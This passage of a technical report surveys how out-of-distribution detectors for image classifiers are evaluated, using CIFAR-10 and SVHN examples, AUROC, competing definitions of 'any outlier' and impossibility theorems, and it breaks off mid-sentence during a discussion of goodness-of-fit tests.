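# Robustness of out-of-distribution detectors to any out-of-distribution input: its meaning and how it is tested

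## What an out-of-distribution detector does and why it should not favour particular outliers

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that works alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. The usual estimate of a model's accuracy holds only for new inputs from the same source as its training data, but in use the model may receive almost anything. When the detector flags an input, a person can examine it or the system can fall back on a cautious default. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem of detecting such inputs to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. They also describe neighbouring fields, such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition, that study much the same task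 under other names.

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, sorts images into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. None of these labels is right for a photograph of a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits from street-view pictures. The classifier still divides a total probability of one among the ten labels, and it may well put most of it on "truck". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% even when the input was random noise.

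An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution P that produced the training data. Otherwise it is an out-of-distribution input, or outlier. The house number is an outlier for the object classifier, but a new photograph of a frog is not.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input a detector score, where a higher score marks the input as more unfamiliar. It flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of outliers it flags.

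Suppose the score is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. Five object photographs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and four images of house numbers score 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them. Raising the threshold to flag fewer object photographs by mistake can mean missing more house numbers.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
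|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. In the example, the house number scores higher than the object photograph in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

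AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use in its average, such as those with a false-alarm rate of 60%. Many papers therefore also report a figure at a single threshold, often labelled "FPR@95", but this label has two meanings. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of a shared benchmark for detectors, counts in-distribution inputs as positive, so its "FPR@95" is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts outliers as positive and uses the same label for the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

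### Ways to compute a score

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that this probability tends to be lower on outliers than on familiar inputs, so it can be useful for ranking inputs even when the probability itself is too high. Such a detector is called post-hoc because it computes its score from an already trained classifier without changing it.

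Distance scores are usually post-hoc as well, but they use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the average feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of an input with features f is its squared Mahalanobis distance, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), to the closest class. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. This method assumes that the features of each class form one bell-shaped cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

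A third approach fits a generative model, which estimates how probable each possible image is, and treats improbable images as outliers. This approach can fail badly on the running example. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39, so the model rated digits, which it had not been trained on, as more probable than the kind of photographs it had been trained on. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, tested a detector of this type on the same pair of datasets and obtained an AUROC of 0.069, far below chance.

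Outlier exposure changes the classifier's training instead of the score. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) adds a second term to the training objective that penalises the classifier for departing from equal class probabilities on a large collection of example outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, these were miscellaneous images from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. In tests on other outlier datasets, the average false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95% fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

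Other detectors try to reconstruct the input and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that it is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts detectors built on large pre-trained models, such as those that learn from images and text together, in a separate category.

### Near and far outliers

House numbers are far outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier because they look nothing like animals or vehicles. A photograph of a pickup truck is a near outlier, because CIFAR-10 includes trucks and automobiles but pickup trucks belong to a class in the related CIFAR-100 collection. Near outliers are usually harder to detect. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that the best detectors for a CIFAR-100 classifier had reached an AUROC close to 0.99 against house numbers but only about 0.85 against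 CIFAR-10 images. Using a large network first trained on some 21,000 categories of image raised the second figure to 0.96, which is also the paper's estimate for a human doing the task by eye. The pre-training images probably included many cars and trucks, so part of the gain may have come from the network having already seen images similar to the outliers.

Researchers distinguish near from far outliers in different ways. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use image content. They count CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's own thousand classes cover too much for content to separate near from far clearly, so for ImageNet they group outlier datasets by how well existing detectors do on them. This makes it partly true by definition that near outliers are harder to detect.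 *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) adopts a numerical measure from earlier work, the estimated probability that a group of classifiers will mistake the outliers for a known class.

However, outliers that resemble the training data can be easier to detect than those that do not. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied skin-lesion classifiers trained on images without ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. Across 40 detection methods and seven benchmarks, most methods performed worse when the foreign object differed in colour from the region that the classifier relies on. For distance-based methods, the paper attributes this to colour changes lying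 largely along directions in which the training features vary greatly, because the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. A hospital that tested its detector only on red ink would therefore overestimate how well it detects ink of other colours.

### From one pair of datasets to many

Early tests used very few kinds of outlier. In their 2016 baseline for confidence scores, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes and against random noise, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97. CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of house-number images, became a popular pair. Lee and colleagues tested on several pairs but used this one to show what each part of their method contributes, with the AUROC rising from 0.899 for the confidence baseline to 0.991 for the full method. Yoon and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis detector in their comparison takes some of its settings from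 a validation portion of the test outliers. When SVHN is the outlier set, the detector is therefore tuned on the same kind of image it is tested on, although Lee and colleagues also offer a way to tune it without any outliers.

By 2022, Yoon and colleagues had counted at least seven detectors with near-perfect results on the pair, too close together to rank. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and introduced OpenOOD to address this. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on an enlarged version of OpenOOD and found that none was consistently best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise finds that, among detectors that use image-and-text models, the best one changes with the training domain. Current studies give a fuller picture by testing more widely. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), for instance, tests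 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, though with only eight outlier datasets.

### The case for covering unseen sources

A short list of outliers is a problem because the builder of a classifier cannot list in advance every source of inputs it may receive once deployed. The object classifier may receive house numbers, but also cartoons, X-rays, screenshots or the output of a broken camera. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, call real outliers "unknown unknowns", and Salehi and colleagues consider it intractable to model all the distributions they might come from.

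Testing a detector on images of house numbers estimates how often it flags house numbers. With thousands of test images the estimate is precise, but only for that dataset. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) makes this its main criticism. In ordinary supervised learning, test results extend to future data because both sets of data come from the same distribution, but nobody has grounds to assume that for outliers.

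A good result also does not show that the detector responds to unfamiliarity. It could be responding to whatever sets the test images apart, such as a large digit in the middle of the frame. Such a detector would do very well on SVHN but accept an X-ray as in-distribution. Testing it on more SVHN images would not reveal the fault, since they also have digits in the middle. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) makes this criticism of detectors fitted on sample outliers. Zhang and colleagues left two once-popular outlier datasets out of their benchmark because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

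A reliable detector must therefore catch outliers from sources that were not used to build, tune or test it. A detector can score highly on the familiar datasets with or without this ability.

Researchers test detectors on public datasets whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. They did not draw these datasets at random from the inputs that deployed systems meet, so one cannot generalise from them to other sources of outliers as one could from a random sample. The number of sources is also small. OpenOOD v1.5 uses six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, and the sample size for generalising to other sources is therefore six, however many images the datasets contain.

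Shafaei and colleagues reject, as a general solution, giving the classifier an eleventh class, "none of these", and training it on examples. They argue that it is unclear whether the class should contain all other natural images or every possible arrangement of pixels, that no finite sample captures its variety, and that a network that did capture it would have to be far more complex. However, learning from example outliers does help a classifier detect outliers from some other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier could detect emojis after outlier exposure with natural photographs. Only experiments can show how far such transfer extends, and success with emojis does not show that the classifier would detect X-rays.

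### The detector that flags everything

One objection is that this requirement is trivial to meet, because a detector that flags every input catches every outlier, whatever its source. Such a detector is useless, since it also rejects all the images of frogs and trucks that the classifier handles well.

The requirement that a detector not favour particular outliers is meaningful only at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the detector may flag at most 5% of in-distribution inputs, it cannot meet the requirement by flagging everything. It could still flag 5% of all inputs at random, which treats every source of outliers equally but catches only 5% of the outliers from each. The detector should therefore have a detection rate well above its false-alarm rate on every source. AUROC contains a similar safeguard, because a detector that gives every input the same score gets 0.5.

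Formal statements of the task do not always require a low false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues define the aim of detection as minimising "open space risk", which is the share of outliers that the detector accepts, divided by the sum of that share and the share of in-distribution inputs that it accepts. A detector that accepts no outliers and only 1% of in-distribution inputs has a risk of zero, the best possible value, despite a false-alarm rate of 99%. However, they evaluate detectors with AUROC and related measures, which do penalise false alarms.

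The choice of false-alarm rate matters a good deal. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the outliers, the confidence baseline has a respectable AUROC of 0.899. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 5% it detects only 32% of the house numbers, while their full method detects 96%. Even a 5% rate may be too high where outliers are rare. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 outliers, and the detector raises 4,995 false alarms. A builder can estimate the false-alarm rate in advance from in-distribution photographs kept out of training, and set the threshold accordingly. The builder can't estimate the detection rate this way for a source of outliers that nobody has listed, because there are no photographs from it to test.

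## The different meanings of robust to any input

A reliable detector needs a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate on every source of outliers, but "every source" can mean very different things. Let F be the set of inputs that a detector flags. Then P(F) is its false-alarm rate, and Q(F) is its detection rate on outliers from an out-distribution Q. The detector is robust over a class 𝒬 of out-distributions if

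P(F) ≤ a, and Q(F) ≥ 1 − b for every Q in 𝒬.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the detector flags at most 5% of in-distribution inputs and at least 90% of the outliers from each Q. The set F must be the same for every Q, so the builder cannot adjust the threshold for each one. The requirement is stricter for a larger class of Q, and it is undefined if no class is stated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, accordingly hold that any formal analysis of a detector must account for its out-distributions.

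Learning theorists often combine the two conditions in one number. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use the risk (1 − α)·P(F) + α·(1 − Q(F)), where α is the share of outliers among the inputs. A useless detector can have a low risk. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything has a risk of 0.001. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that nobody knows α in advance. They set a stronger requirement, that the detector come close to the lowest achievable risk at every α from 0 to 1. At α = 1, the risk counts only missed outliers, so a low false alarm rate cannot make up for them.

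### Six classes of out-distribution

The classes of out-of-distribution inputs in the literature range from every distribution except the training distribution to a list of half a dozen datasets. The examples below are for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Class 𝒬 | A source inside the class | A source outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Every distribution other than P | Ordinary photographs of frogs only | P itself |
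| Every distribution whose support is disjoint from that of P | House numbers | Ordinary photographs of frogs only |
| Every distribution more than a distance τ from the support of P | House numbers, if τ is small enough | Images just beyond the edge of the support |
| Every output of a variation model | House numbers at any permitted angle and brightness | X-rays |
| Every point in a perturbation ball around listed outliers | A listed house number with faint noise | A house number unlike any on the list |
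| Every dataset in a benchmark | The SVHN collection of house numbers | X-rays |

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treat detection over the widest class as a statistical test of whether a single input comes from P or from some other distribution. A source of only ordinary frog photographs belongs to this class because P also produces trucks and ships, although no single photograph from the source looks out of place. So does an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags at most 52.5% of that mixture, even if it flags every house number. There are proofs that no detector covers the whole class.

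Requiring disjoint supports removes these cases. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition in OpenOOD v1.5 is nearly equivalent, since Q must place almost all its probability where P has none. They report finding no such definition in earlier work. Disjoint support is a plausible assumption for house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath remark that one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. The assumption is less clearly plausible for near outliers. Whether a pickup truck has zero probability under P depends on how strictly the collectors kept pickup trucks out of the truck class, and 50,000 training photographs are not enough to determine that.

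Garov and Chaudhuri also study out-distributions whose support lies more than a fixed distance τ from the support of P. They call detecting these "Far-OOD detection", where "far" refers to geometric distance and depends on the metric. In pixel distance, a photograph of a frog shifted slightly to the left can be far from the original. Distance between a network's internal features may follow content more closely, but two different images can have the same features and therefore a distance of zero.

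"Any input" can mean any image that a variation model can generate. The model may rotate and darken a house number by any permitted amount, or vary the settings of an image generator, and the detector must flag every resulting image. This class can be far larger than any dataset, but it excludes X-rays, for example, unless the model can produce them.

Perturbation balls also contain a very large number of images, but this is misleading because the images all look much like the original. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) allows each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels in either direction. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and each can take up to 17 levels, so one ball contains up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780.

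A benchmark tests detectors on a finite list of datasets, such as the six outlier datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 to fit the definition of out-of-distribution, because the content of those images overlapped with CIFAR.

Some classes fall between these. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes a training method that uses the worst outliers in a Wasserstein ball, which contains all the distributions one can reach by moving the probability of a known collection a limited average distance. A detector that is robust over one class is robust over every class inside it, but not necessarily over a larger class that contains it.

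### From distributions to single points

A broken camera may send the same black frame over and over. The out-distribution formed by its frames puts all its probability on one image. A deterministic detector always classifies that image the same way, so its detection rate on these frames is either 100% or 0%.

Now suppose that 𝒬 contains every distribution on some set A of inputs, including those concentrated on single points. If a detector misses even one point of A, its detection rate on the distribution concentrated there is zero. Its worst-case detection rate over 𝒬 is then also zero, the same as for a detector that flags nothing. A detector that flags every point of A catches all of every distribution on A. So for any b below 1, a detector catches at least 1 − b of every distribution on A exactly when it flags every point of A. Requiring it to catch 90% of each distribution is therefore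 as strict as requiring it to catch 100%.

The argument also applies to a randomised detector, which flags input x with probability r(x). Its worst case is the lowest value of r(x) on A, so r(x) must be at least 1 − b at every point in A.

The requirement becomes a requirement on individual points for every class in the table except the benchmark, which treats SVHN as a single distribution. A detector can catch 90% of SVHN's house-number images and miss the rest, and nobody counts the missed images as separate sources.

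Theorists can avoid the problem by excluding concentrated distributions. If the density of every Q is at most c times that of a reference distribution μ, then Q produces inputs in a missed region M at most c·μ(M) of the time. With c = 1,000 and μ(M) equal to one in a million, the detector misses at most 0.1% of the inputs from any Q. Fang and colleagues study a class with density bounds of this sort. Such bounds exclude the camera with its single frame, although a builder may well want the detector to catch that frame.

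### Average and worst-case results

Even when a detector is tested on a finite list of outlier sources, "robust" can refer to its average result or its worst one. In an invented example, two detectors with the same false-alarm rate are tested on three sources of outliers.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 98% | 40% | 79% | 40% |
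| Detector B | 80% | 78% | 76% | 78% | 76% |

A is slightly better on average, and B is much better in the worst case. The average is the right figure for a builder who expects equal numbers of outliers from each source, but a benchmark gives no reason to expect that. If the third source supplied half of the outliers and the other two a quarter each, A would catch about 69% and B 77.5%. The two detectors catch the same share when the third source supplies about 35% of the outliers.

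The average also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. Adding a near-copy of the third source would lower A's average to about 69% and B's to 77.5%. Each detector's worst result would stay the same, but a single harder dataset could lower it a lot.

Neither figure covers a fourth source, such as X-rays, of which B might catch 10% and A 95%. The worst result on a list is only an upper limit on the worst result over any larger class that contains the list. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than pessimistic theorems imply, partly because they encounter "average-case" samples.

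### What should count as an outlier

So far, this report has used an input's source to decide whether it is an outlier, but researchers disagree on whether that is the right test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based automated aircraft landing, describes the definition of out-of-distribution as spanning "a continuum of interpretations". A model trained on images of runways in clear weather will eventually receive an image of one in fog. This is a covariate shift, because the pixels have changed but the object is the same. A runway with an unfamiliar type of vehicle on it is a semantic shift.

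Many researchers want the detector to flag only semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts inputs as in-distribution unless they show a new class, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle changes of style or lighting. Zhang and colleagues likewise say a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Their "full-spectrum" tests add blurred, restyled and newly collected images to the in-distribution test set.

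This choice removes blurred frogs from 𝒬, but it also requires the detector to have a false-alarm rate of at most a on them and on every other harmless variation of P. If a detector flags 30% of blurred frogs, that 30% is now its false-alarm rate on them, whereas the other definition counts it as a detection rate.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that most work on semantic shift ignores other causes of unreliable predictions. They want the detector to flag any input that the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whether the cause is a new class or a change in appearance. Whether to flag an input is therefore what they call "model-specific". For example, a blurred frog may be an outlier for a weak classifier but not for a strong one. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly proposes rejecting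 inputs on which the model's prediction differs from what a person would expect.

| Input to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Flag what does not come from P | Flag new classes only | Flag what the classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Blurred frog, labelled "frog" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred frog, labelled "bird" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Ordinary frog, labelled "bird" | Accept | Accept | Flag |

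The definitions agree only on the house number. Defining the detector's job as flagging the classifier's errors comes closest to what a builder worries about, but the detector must then also catch ordinary mistakes on in-distribution inputs. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed classifier confidence as a score for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. However, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy must trade one of these abilities against the other, and proposes combining two scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a single verdict is also too coarse because risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same type.

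Papers also differ in how they formally define the shifts. Wang, Vaze and Han define semantic shift as a change in how labels depend on inputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same. No detector could identify a shift that literally fit this definition, because the images would look the same as before. Their experiments instead use images of classes absent from training, which is how *COOkeD* defines semantic shift.

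### The objection that classifier scores answer a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors are unsuited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs, whichever kind of shift they are meant to find. A confidence score measures whether the classifier's choice among the known labels is uncertain, and a feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual internal features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on the known classes does not require it to learn features that distinguish such inputs.

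In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) was tested with dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had learned to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs shared the features it used for cats.

Confidence scores were low for some in-distribution images and high for some out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, each with a valid label, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them. Confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs, so detection of the textures fell to about chance.

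To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution images and the test outliers. Even after training on the test outliers, it could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. For a very large network pre-trained on images from across the internet, an error of more than 5% remained on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error "irreducible", which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

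In another experiment relevant to the choice of 𝒬, they selected the feature directions that best distinguished one outlier dataset from in-distribution data. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on that dataset by more than ten percentage points on average across the models they tested. But the detector did worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals when it used the directions selected for ImageNet-OOD. At least for this detector, the best way to measure distance depends on which outliers one expects.

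Defenders of these detectors can reply that a score is useful if it tends to be higher for outliers, even if it does not directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. Even Li and colleagues grant that extensive pre-training generally improves detection. If the aim is to flag the classifier's errors, as Averly and Chao propose, then its uncertainty about the label is also relevant. However, this uncertainty does not help detect confident errors, such as when the classifier labels a house number "truck" with near certainty.

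Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability depends on which different distribution one has in mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are proportional to q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the densities of Q and P. Nobody can compute this ratio without knowing Q. Li and colleagues use this point to criticize generative models, which estimate only p. In their example, P and Q are overlapping bell curves, and a badly wrong model of P detects outliers better than the true one. But the same problem affects any method that is supposed to estimate this probability.

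If the supports are disjoint, the difficulty disappears in principle. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that the exact density of P then separates the groups perfectly, because it is zero on every outlier and positive on every in-distribution input. On this view, density is the right score, and generative models that rate house numbers as more probable than photographs fail because they estimate it badly. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the outliers that matter overlap with P. For people building detectors, it also matters whether anyone can estimate the density well enough to benefit.

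### The conflict between detecting shift and tolerating it

A classifier should stay accurate on blurred images of classes it was trained on, such as frogs, and be unsure about images of anything else, such as house numbers. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar classes often makes it less accurate on altered images of familiar ones. In its tests, some leading detection methods lost about 15% accuracy when the images contained even slight noise. Li and colleagues similarly found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure lost more than 10% accuracy on covariate-shifted images compared with standard training.

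Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the classifier's error under covariate shift:

error ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d.

K is the number of classes, and L is the average detection loss on semantic outliers. The loss reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. As training lowers L towards log K, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower bound on the error rises. d measures how differently classifiers can behave on semantic outliers and on covariate-shifted inputs. C is a constant that depends on the two distributions and the set of possible classifiers. If d is small, a classifier that is unsure about unfamiliar objects will also be unsure about blurred images of frogs.

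The bound shows a conflict only if the two kinds of input are similar enough. When d is large, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the bound then gives no information. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because semantic outliers are so varied that some closely resemble familiar inputs. This is plausible for outliers such as pickup trucks, but much less so for house numbers.

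They also consider the conflict avoidable. It arises when training uses the same uncertainty to mark new classes and to choose among known ones. Their method separates the two, and they report leading detection results with no loss of accuracy under covariate shift. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that training on altered copies of images improved detection both in standard tests and in tests that treat covariate shift as harmless. A post-hoc detector cannot make the classifier's labels less accurate, but it can still reject blurred images of frogs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

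The conflict is harder to avoid when a detector is meant to flag covariate shift. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks to make the same predictions when an object moves or its appearance varies. The better a network does this, the less useful its predictions are for detecting such changes. Wang, Vaze and Han introduce a separate measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to account for this conflict.

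### New kinds of outlier and small perturbations

Papers use "robust detection" for two different abilities. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a score that works on outlier datasets where earlier methods failed and under diverse variations of an image. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) reserves "robust OOD detection" for detecting inputs that an adversary has altered slightly to mislead the detector.

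Neither ability implies the other. A detector could flag house numbers and every image in the perturbation balls around them, yet accept X-rays. Another could flag nearly all unaltered images from every dataset in a benchmark, yet accept a house number after a change too small to see. A detector that flagged every point outside the support of P would have both abilities if the perturbed outliers also lay outside the support, but tests on datasets do not check every point.

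Papers on perturbations also differ on what the detector should do. Under the survey's definition, the detector must stay correct under every small perturbation of an input, so it must accept a slightly altered frog image as in-distribution. This is stricter than the template, which limits false alarms on inputs from P only when they are unaltered. Lorenz and colleagues observe that the meaning of robustness has been ambiguous in this field, because some attacks target the classifier and others the detector. They first describe robustness as the ability to recognise perturbed outliers, but in their experiments they alter in-distribution images to fool the classifier and measure whether the detector flags them. In these tests, the detector should flag a frog image altered to make the classifier answer "truck", which would be a false alarm under the survey's definition.

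## Proofs that no detector catches every distribution

A detector that is robust over the widest class of out-distributions, every distribution except P, would be a universal goodness-of-fit test, which can test whether data came from P against any alternative. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath formalise detection as a test whose statistic is the detector score. Statisticians call the false-alarm rate the size of the test and the detection rate its power. A goodness-of-fit test normally uses a whole sample, but a detector must assess one input at a time because the classifier is about to label it.

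### Every score has blind spots

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any given score does no better than chance on some out-distributions, even if it uses perfect knowledge of P. The condition is that, with positive probability, an input drawn from P has the same score as other inputs P can produce. There is then a distribution Q, different from P, whose inputs have exactly the same score distribution as inputs from P. At every threshold, the detection rate on Q equals the false-alarm rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

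Practical scores almost inevitably meet the condition. A score stored as a 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so vast numbers of images must share a score.

Sampling from P is equivalent to drawing a score and then drawing an input from among those with that score. We can construct Q by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing the distribution of inputs with a given score. If a set A has probability s among the inputs with a given score, we multiply the weight of A by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and rescale, which lowers the probability of A to λs/(λs + 1 − s). With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, it falls to one third.

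Each value of λ gives a different Q, so a score misses infinitely many distributions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a version with two such distributions and concludes that a single score cannot tell all types of shift apart. It proposes computing several statistics for each input. This catches some of the distributions that a single score misses, but the same construction still works if several inputs have the same value for every statistic.

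In a small example, P produces only four inputs, and Q and R are two out-distributions. One detector scores each input by its negative log-likelihood, −ln P. The other gives a score of 1 to the first and third inputs and 0 to the rest.

| Input | P | Q | R | Likelihood score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1 |
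| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0 |

Under both P and Q, the likelihood score is 1.20 with probability 0.6 and 1.61 with probability 0.4. It therefore cannot separate Q from P, and its AUROC is 0.5. The other score has an AUROC of 0.75 on Q, the highest any score can achieve there. On R, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.8 and the other score has 0.5.

By the theorem, every detector has some Q that it cannot detect, but this Q may differ from one detector to another. If Q is known and differs from P, the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) does better than chance, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other score has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. The difficulty is that a single detector must handle every possible Q.

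Zhang and colleagues also give an example in the plane. P is a standard bell-shaped distribution around the origin, so its density depends only on distance from the origin. Suppose every point drawn from P is moved onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. A likelihood score cannot detect the change, although a plot of a few points would show it. A rule that flags only points exactly on the diagonal catches every moved point and raises no false alarms, because a point drawn from P has zero probability of landing on that line.

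### Restricting P to the inputs a detector accepts

A simpler construction works against any detector with a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector flags 5% of inputs from P. Let Q be P restricted to the inputs that the detector accepts, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The detector never flags anything from Q, so it does worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

However, this Q is almost the same as P. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs, is only 0.05. Q assigns any set at most 1/0.95 times the probability that P does, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could catch at most 5.3% of the inputs from Q. It is unreasonable to criticise this detector for catching none.

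Other blind spots are much further from P. Frogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the detector accepts 95% of them, the distribution of accepted frog photographs is at total variation distance 0.905 from P, but the detector flags none of them. Another detector with the same false-alarm rate could flag up to 53% of these photographs by flagging only frogs, but it would miss everything else.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove a "no free lunch" theorem with much the same reasoning. If half of the inputs are outliers, a detector that flags the set F has an error rate of

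½ · (1 + P(F) − Q(F)).

On any Q with Q(F) ≤ P(F), the detector's error rate is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing. The theorem as stated is trivial because it allows Q = P, which satisfies the inequality. Restricting P to the accepted inputs gives an example where Q differs from P. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is stronger in another respect, because a single Q defeats a score at every threshold.

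### From many samples to one input

Statisticians had studied the same trade-off for tests on whole samples. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, considers the ways in which data can depart from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The density might tilt to one side, bulge in the middle or ripple. There are infinitely many such shapes, and one can choose them to be perpendicular, which means that the product of any two averages to zero. Janssen proves that a test with false-alarm rate α has a limited budget of power to divide among them:

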